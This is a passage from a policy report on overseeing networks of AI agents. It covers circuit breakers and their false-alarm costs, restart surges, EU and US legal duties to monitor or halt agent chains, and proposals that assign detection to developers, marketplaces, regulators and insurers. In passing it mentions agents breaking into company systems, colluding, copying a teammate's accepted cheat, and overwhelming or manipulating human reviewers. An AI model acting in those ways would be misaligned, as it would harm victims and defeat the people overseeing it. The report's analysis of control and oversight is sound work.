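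Agents might also act before the halt. If A knows that the group's 400th message will trigger a quarantine, it has a reason to send its most important requests first and copy any files it may need. Investors have the same incentive to sell before a market halts trading.

### Essential services

A halt in share trading inconveniences investors, but shops and hospitals stay open. If the agent economy becomes as closely tied to the human one as Tomašev and colleagues expect, a general pause in agent activity could stop deliveries, bookings and payments.

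Their breaker would spare essential activity, but somebody would have to define what counts as essential. Agents in their framework register for roles such as data analyst. We could not tell from that role whether D is essential, because the same agent might analyse a company's accounts for the adviser and forecast a hospital's need for blood. If callers could label their own tasks as essential, many would do so to avoid delays, and anyone with something to hide would do the same.

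The operator could instead exempt approved customers, such as hospitals, but it would then need to know whom each agent represents and what that party has authorised it to do. Business Quarter notes that financial firms will have to establish the same facts when agents start transactions. Even an exemption may not be enough when an approved agent depends on others. The hospital's request to D would still fail if D needed data from a paused agent.

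### The price of a false alarm

A monitor that raises ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day may still be useful if people review the alarms. Automatic halts need a stricter standard, because each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is true, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless halt, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

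With ten true alarms for every 1,000 false ones, *H* must be more than 100 times *C*. This is a good reason to respond in stages. Suppose each response would prevent £100,000 of harm if the danger is real. Friction that costs £10 when the alarm is false is worth applying if the chance of real danger is above about one in 10,000. A quarantine that costs £1,000 requires a chance above about 1%, and a general pause that costs £1 million requires more than 90%. An operator would normally save the pause for much larger dangers, but has the least past experience from which to estimate *p* in those cases.

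What a circuit breaker measures matters as much as its threshold. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shutoff at $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital. But Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading, so it must have exceeded that rate on ordinary days. A limit on orders without a matching customer request would have been more useful. In the financial report example, the operator could count repeated requests instead of all messages, so that a busy results day alone would not trigger a halt.

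### Starting again

The E-mini market reopened after five seconds, and regulators published their explanation of the crash almost five months later. Tomašev and colleagues are stricter, requiring analysts to classify the problem before full operation resumes. That is sensible if the cause may still be dangerous, but it could keep thousands of businesses waiting while analysts collect records from several owners, some of whom may not cooperate. They call for safe ways to resume after an unwarranted interruption but do not specify them.

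The auction that restarts an exchange finds a price at which people are willing to trade again. Agent networks have no equivalent signal that the trouble is over. During the halt, A's news may have gone out of date, its access tokens may have expired, and its client may have bought a report elsewhere. A would need to check all of this before continuing, or it might act on outdated information.

The backlog is another danger when the network restarts. In the earlier jam, where customers sent two copies of every unanswered request, 330 requests were unanswered after minute 4. If the operator pauses everything for one minute at that point, another 90 build up, and 90 more arrive when D restarts, so D receives 510 even if customers send each request only once. If they then go back to sending two copies, D receives 910 in the next minute. If they can send only one copy, the load falls by ten requests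 a minute and takes 41 minutes to return to D's capacity. Deleting duplicates before the restart or letting customers back in small groups would be faster.

Chiodo and Müller describe a similar surge in electricity demand. If several suppliers' programs independently select 2 a.m. as the cheapest time to run household appliances, they may switch on so many at once that the grid becomes unstable. Agents that all receive the same restart time could overload their shared tools in the same way.

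### Crashes and capabilities

A pause can end a market crash because the danger comes from the speed of events. Once the loop stops and buyers have had time to look at prices, nothing may be left to drive another fall. A pause alone does not remove a new capability. If agents A, B, C and D have found a way to break into banks, they will still know how after an hour's quarantine, unless the pause also erases their records.

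The method may also be easy to copy. The team that Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues tested improved just by adopting new rules for working together. Stopping such a team would not affect anyone else who had the rules.

A pause is therefore useful against a new capability mainly because it gives people time to respond. Owners can withdraw a tool or a permission, developers can change a model, and possible victims can repair their systems. Tomašev and colleagues also propose controls that could stay in place after a restart. An operator could disable tools that let agents modify themselves, or require agents that run code to go through a slower, monitored gateway to reach agents that hold data. In the example, the gateway could limit what C and D do together, but it would also slow every honest financial report.

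These controls work only inside the market that applies them. Breeden warned that freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people can break their safeguards. Somebody could therefore rebuild a dangerous group of agents elsewhere, and defenders would have to use the time before that happens to fix whatever the group could exploit.

Circuit breakers are well suited to retry jams, runaway spending, price spirals and sudden selling with no news behind it. All of these produce a fast change in something an operator can count, and slowing the agents removes much of the danger. Breakers only partly help with a break-in. Cutting off the attackers limits the damage, as it did at Hugging Face, but it doesn't recover stolen data, and the credentials still need replacing.

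Circuit breakers are poorly suited to slow or steady harms. Sellers that match each other's prices may keep them high for months without any sudden change. The client who wants to write fake invoices needs only three ordinary requests. An agent that copies a teammate's accepted cheat may copy it again after a restart if the record remains. And a group that gains one new skill a month could become dangerous without exceeding its usual number of messages.

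## Who has a legal duty to watch or to stop a combination of agents?

Someone has to operate a circuit breaker, and stock exchanges operate theirs because regulators require it. A legal duty to watch applies before anything goes wrong, and a company can breach it even if nobody is hurt. Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. Fear of liability may persuade a company to watch its agents, but the law doesn't require the company to watch them unless it also imposes a duty.

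Suppose the four-agent financial report goes badly wrong in December 2026, even though each agent does what its owner said it would do. Agent C copies figures exactly as the filings print them, and Agent D reads every figure as thousands of euros, both as documented. One filing gives the manufacturer's debts in single euros, so D makes them look a thousand times larger. Agent A writes that the manufacturer is close to collapse, and the adviser sends the report to its clients. They sell their shares at a loss, a bank withdraws a loan, and the manufacturer closes a factory.

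### What the EU's AI Act requires now

Suppose first that all four owners are in the European Union and built their own agents. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, though it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The Act sets separate duties for the developer of a model, the provider of a system (who develops it and puts it on the market or into use under its own name), and the deployer.

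Most duties on providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents are not necessarily high-risk. The classification depends on the work an agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places research agents at lower risk unless their results feed into high-risk decisions, and finance agents at high risk if they assess creditworthiness. The Act's list covers only the creditworthiness of people, so a report on a manufacturer falls outside it. The remaining rules are mainly bans on harmful manipulation and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and neither would have caught D's mistake.

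If the adviser's client had asked the same four agents to assess loan applicants, the chain would have been doing high-risk work. The provider of a high-risk system must keep logs, let a person interrupt the system, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. The provider must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The deployer must monitor the system in use, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and inform the provider and the authorities.

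One sentence in the Act comes close to creating a duty to watch a combination of agents. It requires providers, where relevant, to analyze how their system interacts with other AI systems as part of their monitoring after sale. But each provider is responsible only for its own system and, like D's owner, may not know which other systems are involved.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
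|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Keep logs, allow human oversight, correct or withdraw the system | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
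| Monitor use, and suspend it if dangerous | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Monitor after sale, and report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As amended, the Act's *Article 113* postpones only three sections of one chapter. The duties to monitor systems after sale and to report incidents are in a different chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The most natural reading is that no provider has to carry out either duty yet.

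Guidance on both duties is still to come. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident, how to judge whether an AI system caused it, and when a provider becomes aware of it. Causation will be hard to establish in a chain, because the owners of C and D could each honestly conclude that their own agent caused nothing. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. Even after the duties begin, a type of system already on the market before the cut-off date will be exempt until its design changes significantly.

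### Developers of the largest models

Model developers already have duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others, partly based on their autonomy and use of tools. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and includes collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a developer should consider.

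These duties might lead a developer to test groups of agents before releasing a model. They fit an open marketplace less well, because each developer answers only for its own model. If A, B, C and D run on models from four different developers, each developer may assess its own model, but none has to assess the team. A group built from smaller models could fall outside these rules entirely. A developer also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and B's owner has no duty to tell the developer of B's model that a report went wrong.

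The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that would not stop copies that people had already downloaded.

### Does a chain assembled at run time have a provider?

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would prevent a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing a task among several agents, each too limited to count as high-risk. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, quotes the rule that "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The rule extends to agents that work through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Gowling WLG, a law firm, also reads the draft as requiring companies to assess groups of agents from end to end.

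This works well for a team that one company designs. But in the loan example, A chose B, C and D a few seconds before they started work. No company developed the four as a product, wrote instructions for them as a group or stated their joint purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A group can therefore count as a single system for classification even when nobody clearly qualifies as its provider.

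The provider of A is the best candidate, because A's job is to assemble such groups. If a software company had sold A to the adviser for general research, the adviser could become the provider by using A to assess borrowers. Article 25 of the Act transfers a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article. Its current draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that the Act does not clearly define the boundaries of a model or a system, so it is often uncertain who becomes a provider after one is changed.

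The owners of B, C and D may also have more duties than they expect. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service will not help if the advertising encourages them. D's owner, who sells general data analysis, would have to exclude loan decisions consistently or prepare for the high-risk rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns that an agent's classification can also change when somebody connects it to new data or tools. Its example is a document summariser that a team connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants.

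A change of partners might also count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a system modified in this way is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues argue that choosing a tool from a documented list is not a substantial modification if the provider has tested for it. They think the hardest case is an agent that extends its own scope by combining tools.

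Neither answer suits an open marketplace. If every new set of partners made a new system, A would need a new assessment for each report. If new partners never made a new system, A's provider could assess A once with three familiar partners and then let it hire anyone. The provider could instead assess A against limits, such as a list of permitted kinds of partner and task. But to set those limits, the provider would have to predict what a new group might be able to do, and current tests don't make that reliably possible.

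Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that companies could not lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its behaviour drifted in ways they could not trace. They described the requirements as already binding. The July amendment has since postponed those requirements, so the argument does not apply yet but could become important in December 2027.

The number of owners also affects enforcement. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, so it could examine a product like OpenAI's Dots as a whole. Four unrelated owners might come under four national authorities. Those authorities can investigate jointly, demand documents and order a company to withdraw a system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The closed factory and the clients' losses would not clearly meet that test.

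### Financial, security and platform rules

The adviser's strongest duties come from financial law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most investment firms since January 2025, though some small advisers are exempt. A firm must have ways to detect unusual activity in its computer systems, contain incidents and report major ones to its regulator. It must also vet its technology suppliers, keep a register of its contracts with them, and secure the right to end those contracts. Nannini and colleagues observe that contracts pass these requirements down to the companies that supply agents.

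An agent that hires strangers within seconds fits badly with such rules. A cautious firm would let A hire only suppliers the firm had already checked, so A would no longer be using an open marketplace. But DORA defines technology services as those provided on an ongoing basis. If A hired B once, for a single report, the adviser could argue that the supplier rules did not apply. D's confusion over units was also not a security incident in any ordinary sense, so the adviser would probably not have had to report it.

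The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold on its own as well as connected devices. Under Chapter 8 of the Act (2024), the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from December 2027. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. This is the clearest reporting duty agent builders now have. The duty may not cover an agent that customers use only as an online service, and no attacker exploited a flaw in C or D.

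Nannini and colleagues find a gap between these laws. The EU's general rules on product safety probably don't cover software on its own, and the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than safety. If an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, no general law requires its maker to show in advance that normal use won't hurt anyone.

The EU's Digital Services Act could apply to some agent marketplaces, because a registry that publishes other companies' agent cards resembles the online platforms the Act regulates. If it counts as one, the registry would have to give people a way to report illegal listings and decide on those reports. If it learned of a suspected crime that threatened someone's life or safety, it would have to tell the authorities. The rules on checking traders' identities apply to platforms where consumers buy from businesses, so they would not cover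 a registry used only by companies. No marketplace is involved if A fetches B's card directly from B's website.

Platform law also bars governments from imposing a general obligation on the services it covers to monitor the information they store or transmit. An EU country therefore could not easily order a registry to inspect all its traffic for dangerous combinations of agents, unless EU lawmakers made an exception. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce systemic risks, but nobody has settled whether visiting agents count as users.

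Payment companies already have a legal duty to watch for financial crime. Rules against money laundering in both the EU and the United States require them to monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and, in some cases, hold a payment back. In the fake-invoice scheme, the small fees that A paid to B, C and D would have looked ordinary. A payment company's best chance to notice the fraud would have come when the manufacturer paid the invoice, after the agents had finished.

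### Who would pay in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software, including software used online. Unless somebody substantially modifies them, agents already on sale by then remain under the 1985 rules, which left the status of software uncertain.

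The directive suits combinations of agents better than most of the laws above. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. D's owner could not defend D merely by showing that it followed its documentation. If it was foreseeable that other agents would send figures in different units, a court might expect D to check the units. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

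However, the directive compensates only people, and only for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If the chain had erased the client's family photographs, the client might have a claim. The manufacturer can't use the directive because it is a company, and the investors can't because their loss was purely financial. Both would have to rely on contracts, financial law or national rules on negligence. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposal for common EU rules on fault-based claims involving AI.

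Data protection law is similarly strict about responsibility. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation remains responsible for personal data when its agent acts autonomously. That rule would help a person whose data the chain had misused, but it wouldn't cover a company's debts, which are not personal data.

### The United States

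The United States has no federal law that requires anyone to monitor groups of agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, that experts doubt current law covers rogue agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. After agents broke into other companies' systems last summer, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer about who is liable. One difficulty is that the main federal anti-hacking law punishes intentional access, and in such cases there may be no person who intended it.

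California has the main state law in force on the most advanced models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One false financial report would fall far below that threshold. The owners of B, C and D also have no duties under the law unless they train such models themselves. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

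Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone. A victim must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. The adviser would be the easiest to sue because it chose to use A and sent out the report. Its clients could also rely on their contracts and on the duty of loyalty and care that investment advisers owe them. The manufacturer would find it harder to sue, because American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The owners of B, C and D could argue that they had no reason to foresee what A would do with their work.

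Negligence law seldom requires one company to protect strangers from another company. If D's owner noticed something odd in A's requests, the owner would usually have no duty to investigate A or warn anyone. The owner would be more likely to be liable if it knew that D was helping to cause harm and let it continue.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, is of limited use here because American common law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation. A court would normally treat A as the adviser's tool, so the adviser can't blame A as it might blame a disobedient employee. But the adviser would probably count as a customer of the company behind B, and customers are not usually liable for an independent contractor's mistakes unless they chose the contractor carelessly. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system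 from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Nannini and colleagues report that NIST, the federal standards agency, asked for comments early in 2026 on problems with AI agents, including hidden malicious instructions, identity and governance controls, and that it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. NIST's standards are voluntary, but they could matter in court, because a company that ignored a widely accepted standard would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

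### Singapore, the United Kingdom and an international report

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agents, and inform users. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

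In May 2026 Singapore also hosted a meeting of researchers, companies and officials that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Neither this document nor its companion report on managing the risks of agents is binding. The companion report sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, the ability to interrupt an agent, and stability when many agents interact. It spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and states that none of them can make agents safe alone.

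Casper and Mindermann also say that practices for groups of agents are still being researched, and they list monitoring deployed groups as a research priority. This weakens the case for blaming only governments for the lack of a legal duty, because even if a law required companies to monitor combinations of agents today, nobody could tell them which method would work.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has been considering how payment rules should apply when an agent pays on a person's behalf. UK payment companies must already refund most payments that a customer did not authorise. New rules could clarify when a customer has authorised an agent's purchase, but they would do little about the false report, because the client willingly paid for everything the agents did.

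### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that a new technology rarely needs a new legal category. The Commission considers its definitions broad enough for agents, and its draft treats linked agents as one system. Somebody owns or uses every agent, and that party can't shift the blame to software. If courts make companies pay for harm, companies will have a reason to watch their agents, and they can choose better methods than lawmakers could specify in advance. The White House's preference for lawsuits relies on a similar argument.

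Other writers think the law relies too heavily on fixed purposes and roles. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the AI Act for assuming a fixed purpose and two rigid roles, provider and deployer, when an agent works out new steps as it goes. The paper goes too far in calling every intermediate step unforeseeable, since a provider can foresee that an agent able to run code may damage files. Its point about roles is stronger, and Steptoe, a law firm, likewise says that decentralised systems strain liability rules built on clearly defined responsibilities. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, written by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that EU rules give little guidance on how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the loss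 when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Liability can also be spread too thinly to give anyone a reason to monitor. Suppose monitoring the whole chain would cost €100,000 a year and remove a 2% yearly chance of €10 million in damage, for an expected saving of €200,000 a year. If the adviser expected to pay all the damages, it would buy the monitoring. If the four owners expected to share them equally, each would save only €50,000, and none would buy it alone. They could agree to split the cost, but companies whose agents have just met won't have done so. The incentive is weaker still if victims can't trace the chain or an owner can't pay. Insurance might help, but Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers have been excluding AI from their policies.

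On this evidence, existing law is better at assigning liability for harm than at requiring anyone to watch the agents. The adviser would probably be liable to its clients, whichever agent made the mistake. But no law required any of the four owners to check whether C and D used the same units or what the agents could do together.

The table shows the duties as of December 2026. An entry is "binding" if a law in force in the EU or the United States requires at least part of the task, "voluntary" if an official code or framework recommends it, and "absent" if neither applies. Every binding entry for a company concerns its own model, product, systems or customers.

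| Party | Detect | Report | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Binding for the most capable models | Binding for serious incidents with those models | Binding if the European Commission orders it; otherwise voluntary |
| Agent builder | Voluntary | Binding in the EU for exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Binding if an EU authority orders it; otherwise voluntary |
| Deployer | Binding for most EU financial firms; otherwise voluntary | Binding for major technology incidents at those firms; otherwise voluntary | Binding for those firms, which must contain incidents; otherwise voluntary |
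| Tool provider | Absent | Binding in the EU for exploited flaws, if it sells software; otherwise absent | Absent |
| Marketplace operator | Absent | Binding for suspected threats to life or safety, if it counts as an EU hosting service | Binding to decide on reports of illegal listings, on the same condition |
| Protocol steward | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Payment company | Binding for financial crime | Binding for financial crime | Binding for some suspicious payments |
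| User | Absent | Absent | Absent |

In December 2027, the entries for builders and deployers will become binding in all three columns for many high-risk agents in the EU. The new duties would then cover a chain that assesses loan applicants, if the authorities can decide who its provider is, but not a chain that writes reports on manufacturers.

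## Who should be responsible for detecting and halting?

When agent D overstated the manufacturer's debts a thousandfold, all four owners could truthfully say that their own agents had worked as documented. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm that many people contributed to. Tomašev and colleagues see the same problem in large networks of agents, and warn that central oversight may not be possible. Lawmakers who want combinations of agents to be monitored therefore have to decide who should do it.

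### Three tests for placing a duty

A duty to detect or halt a danger should go to someone who can do it. If several parties can, there is a good case for choosing the one that can do it most cheaply, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose D has 300 business customers. D's owner could add a check on units for €3,000, or each customer could build its own for €500, which would cost €150,000 in total. The duty should then go to D's owner, even though the clients could more easily sue the adviser.

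The answer is different for other dangers. The adviser is the only owner who knows that the requests to B, C and D belong to one report, so it is best placed to notice that the finished report makes no sense. In the fake-invoice scheme, only the client knows the purpose, but a duty on the client would be useless. A new capability may be visible only to somebody who combines several companies' records.

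The party that detects a danger may also be unable to stop it. In July, Hugging Face could see the break-in, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. A workable scheme would also need a duty to pass on warnings and a contact at each company with the authority to act on them.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can do most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Activity on its hosted model, across many customers | Agents on that hosted model | Fix flaws shared by every agent on the model |
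| Deployer | Its own agent's messages | Its own agent | Correct that agent's mistakes |
| Deployer of the orchestrator | More of the chain than anyone else | Any further work it would have sent out | Check the combined result |
| Marketplace operator | Traffic between many owners, if it relays the messages | Access to its marketplace | Spot patterns across groups |
| Protocol steward | No traffic | Nothing | Set a common format for records |
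| Independent overseer | Records that others must share | Whatever the law or a contract allows | Investigate across companies |
| Insurer | Claims, and what customers disclose | Cover, but not a running agent | Compare losses across companies |
| Public regulator | Whatever it can legally demand | Any company within its reach, usually slowly | Make one rule for everyone |

### The case for and against each candidate

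Of the companies that already watch agents, model developers have the widest view. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests that developers should test how their models interact with competitors' models and publish the results. It adds that governments might require this, because companies may be reluctant to share data. But a developer can't foresee every group of agents its model will join, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that few legal systems hold anyone liable for what they could neither foresee nor control.

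That argument also protects deployers, but less well, because they choose to switch their agents on. Mik (2026) writes in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that the legal scholar Deborah DeMott also regards an agent as a mere tool, so responsibility would stay with the companies behind it. But customers increasingly give agents broad instructions, such as to make a million dollars, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will have reliable ways to limit what such an agent does.

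Ordinary users are even weaker candidates. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did. People with the weaker model could see their own deals but had nothing to compare them with, and in the survey afterwards they rated them about as fair as people with the stronger model rated theirs.

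Protocol stewards fail the first two tests but do well on the third, because one line in a standard can affect every company that adopts it. The *Cascade into Doom* essay suggests a universal identifier for agents, like the addresses computers use on the internet. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think protocols may affect agents' conduct as much as laws do. Stewards could reasonably be required to provide fields for identity and tracing, but it would make no sense to blame them for missing an attack.

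The main argument for public regulators is that companies pay to protect themselves and have little reason to pay for everyone else's safety. The *Cascade into Doom* essay therefore treats systemic risk as a job for governments. But regulators may lack the means to do that job. Evans and colleagues doubt that the SEC could fight collusion between AI trading systems by hiring business graduates with spreadsheets. They want governments to have their own AI systems to audit companies' systems, and other systems to audit the government's.

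Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that no one can oversee such groups, because people can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents at once. He says governments should outlaw large swarms. A ban could work against one company that launches 10,000 agents, but it might not cover an open marketplace where 10,000 owners each run a single agent, since no owner would be running a swarm.

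### If capability lies in the arrangement

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also think that general intelligence may arise from groups of agents. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that such a network's intelligence will lie in its rules, procedures and feedback, and concludes that accountability must lie there too. A regulator can't inspect a group that keeps re-forming, but it can ask who designed the orchestration, what that design permits, and who is responsible for the result.

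Neely's conclusion fits the experiment in which three unchanged models solved more problems after adopting new rules for working together. It also suggests dividing the duty between two companies. The builder of agent A designed how A chooses and instructs other agents, so it can correct a bad method for all its customers at once. The adviser deployed A, so it can stop a particular report.

However, some arrangements have no designer. *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli's earlier essay on the July incident, stresses that the agents needed only a message board and no commander. In *Who governs the swarm?*, he describes an experiment in which agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent preferred it when tested alone. Thousands of bargains between agents can likewise produce customs that nobody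 authorised, even if each owner authorised every bargain its agent made.

Bariach and Law (2026) conclude in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that developers should put as much effort into the conditions under which agents meet as into the agents themselves. When no one designed the group, this makes whoever controls the meeting place responsible. In July that was OpenAI, which ran the package store, and in a marketplace it would be the operator.

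### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues spread the work across four layers because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes. They do not assign every measure to an organisation, so the last column of the table includes the most natural candidates for the rest.

| Layer | Main measures | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Gateways to the outside, verified identities, reputations, bonds, circuit breakers | The marketplace operator |
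| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, containment, regular recertification | Developers and builders, with certifiers checking their work |
| Monitoring and oversight | Risk tracking, staged attacks, investigation of failures | Several independent bodies with trained staff and the power to intervene |
| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Governments and courts, with licensed auditors and insurers |

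To enter such a market, D would need a safety certificate and a verified legal owner. Before taking a job with serious consequences, it would deposit a bond. A program called a smart contract would hold D's fee until an AI judge from an independent body had compared the work with the agreed terms. If the terms required figures in single euros, the judge could catch D's mistake before A used them. If D behaved maliciously or negligently, it could lose the bond, which would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

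A bond deters cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If an agent could gain £1,000 by cheating and the market caught 5% of cheats, the bond would have to be more than £20,000. With better detection, a smaller bond is enough, so the first layer depends on the third.

The framework also depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer misses 20% of dangerous groups and the misses are unrelated, only 0.16% (0.2⁴) get past all four. But if all four layers rely on the same identity register, and 5% of dangerous groups have false identities that defeat every layer, the share that gets through rises to about 5.2%, more than 30 times as many.

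People would also have to approve any payment, code execution or external message before it took effect. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a capable group might overwhelm or manipulate these reviewers, and recommend starting with narrow uses that people can control and trying out several market designs.

### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller would start with a public register of important automated systems. Each entry would record what a system is, who controls it, where it operates and roughly how it behaves. Registering every program would be impossible, and many companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so only systems above some threshold of scale or risk would have to be registered. Smaller companies could consult the register without joining it.

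They argue that even a register limited to government systems might help. If it made 10% of all systems visible, it would reduce the interactions between invisible systems by 19% (1 − 0.9²). This is correct if any system is equally likely to meet any other, but in most of that 19% the register would describe only one of the two systems. Both would be on it in just 1% of all interactions (0.1²). The 1% figure matters more for someone trying to work out what two systems can do together.

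Chiodo and Müller also propose licences for the companies or people who develop and deploy such systems. Applicants would study safe deployment and pass a test, and a regulator could withdraw the licence after serious harm, just as dangerous drivers can lose theirs. They see no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk work, since licences cost little and would cover small developers whom regulators would otherwise never notice.

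Hadfield and Koh consider licensing the agents themselves for fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. A licensed agent might have to use approved platforms that allow monitoring. This comes closer to overseeing combinations, because dealings between licensed agents would be visible on the platform. A licence alone would not have prevented the false report, because C and D could both have passed a test and still used different units.

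### Private regulators and insurers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 that governments should license private companies to do much of the regulating. The government would set the required results, and regulated companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. Tomašev and colleagues adopt the idea and suggest auditors and insurers for the role. Competition should encourage these regulators to develop better monitoring than a ministry could specify in advance.

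Competition among private regulators could also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators, with the power to withdraw their licences. The government would then have to measure each regulator's results. It could measure a drop in fraudulent payments, but it would struggle to measure how many new capabilities went undetected, because no one has validated a method of finding them in a live market.

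Insurance could restore the incentive to monitor that is lost when liability is split among several owners. In the earlier example, none of the four owners would pay €100,000 a year to monitor the chain, although monitoring would save them an expected €200,000 in total. A single insurer covering all four would bear that whole expected loss, so it would gain by requiring the monitoring or even paying for it. Four separate insurers would each bear only one owner's share and have as little incentive as the owners did. A marketplace could solve this by requiring its members to join a common insurance pool.

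Tomašev and colleagues would let insurers set premiums by risk and refuse agents with poor controls, which would keep uninsured agents out of the market. But insurers need losses to be mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing €1 million of damage. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, rarely more than 20. If all the agents run on one model with one hidden flaw, it may pay nothing for decades and then €1 billion at once. Such shared mistakes, which Hadfield and Koh also expect, may make the worst failures uninsurable without a government guarantee.

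### Treating the group as a firm

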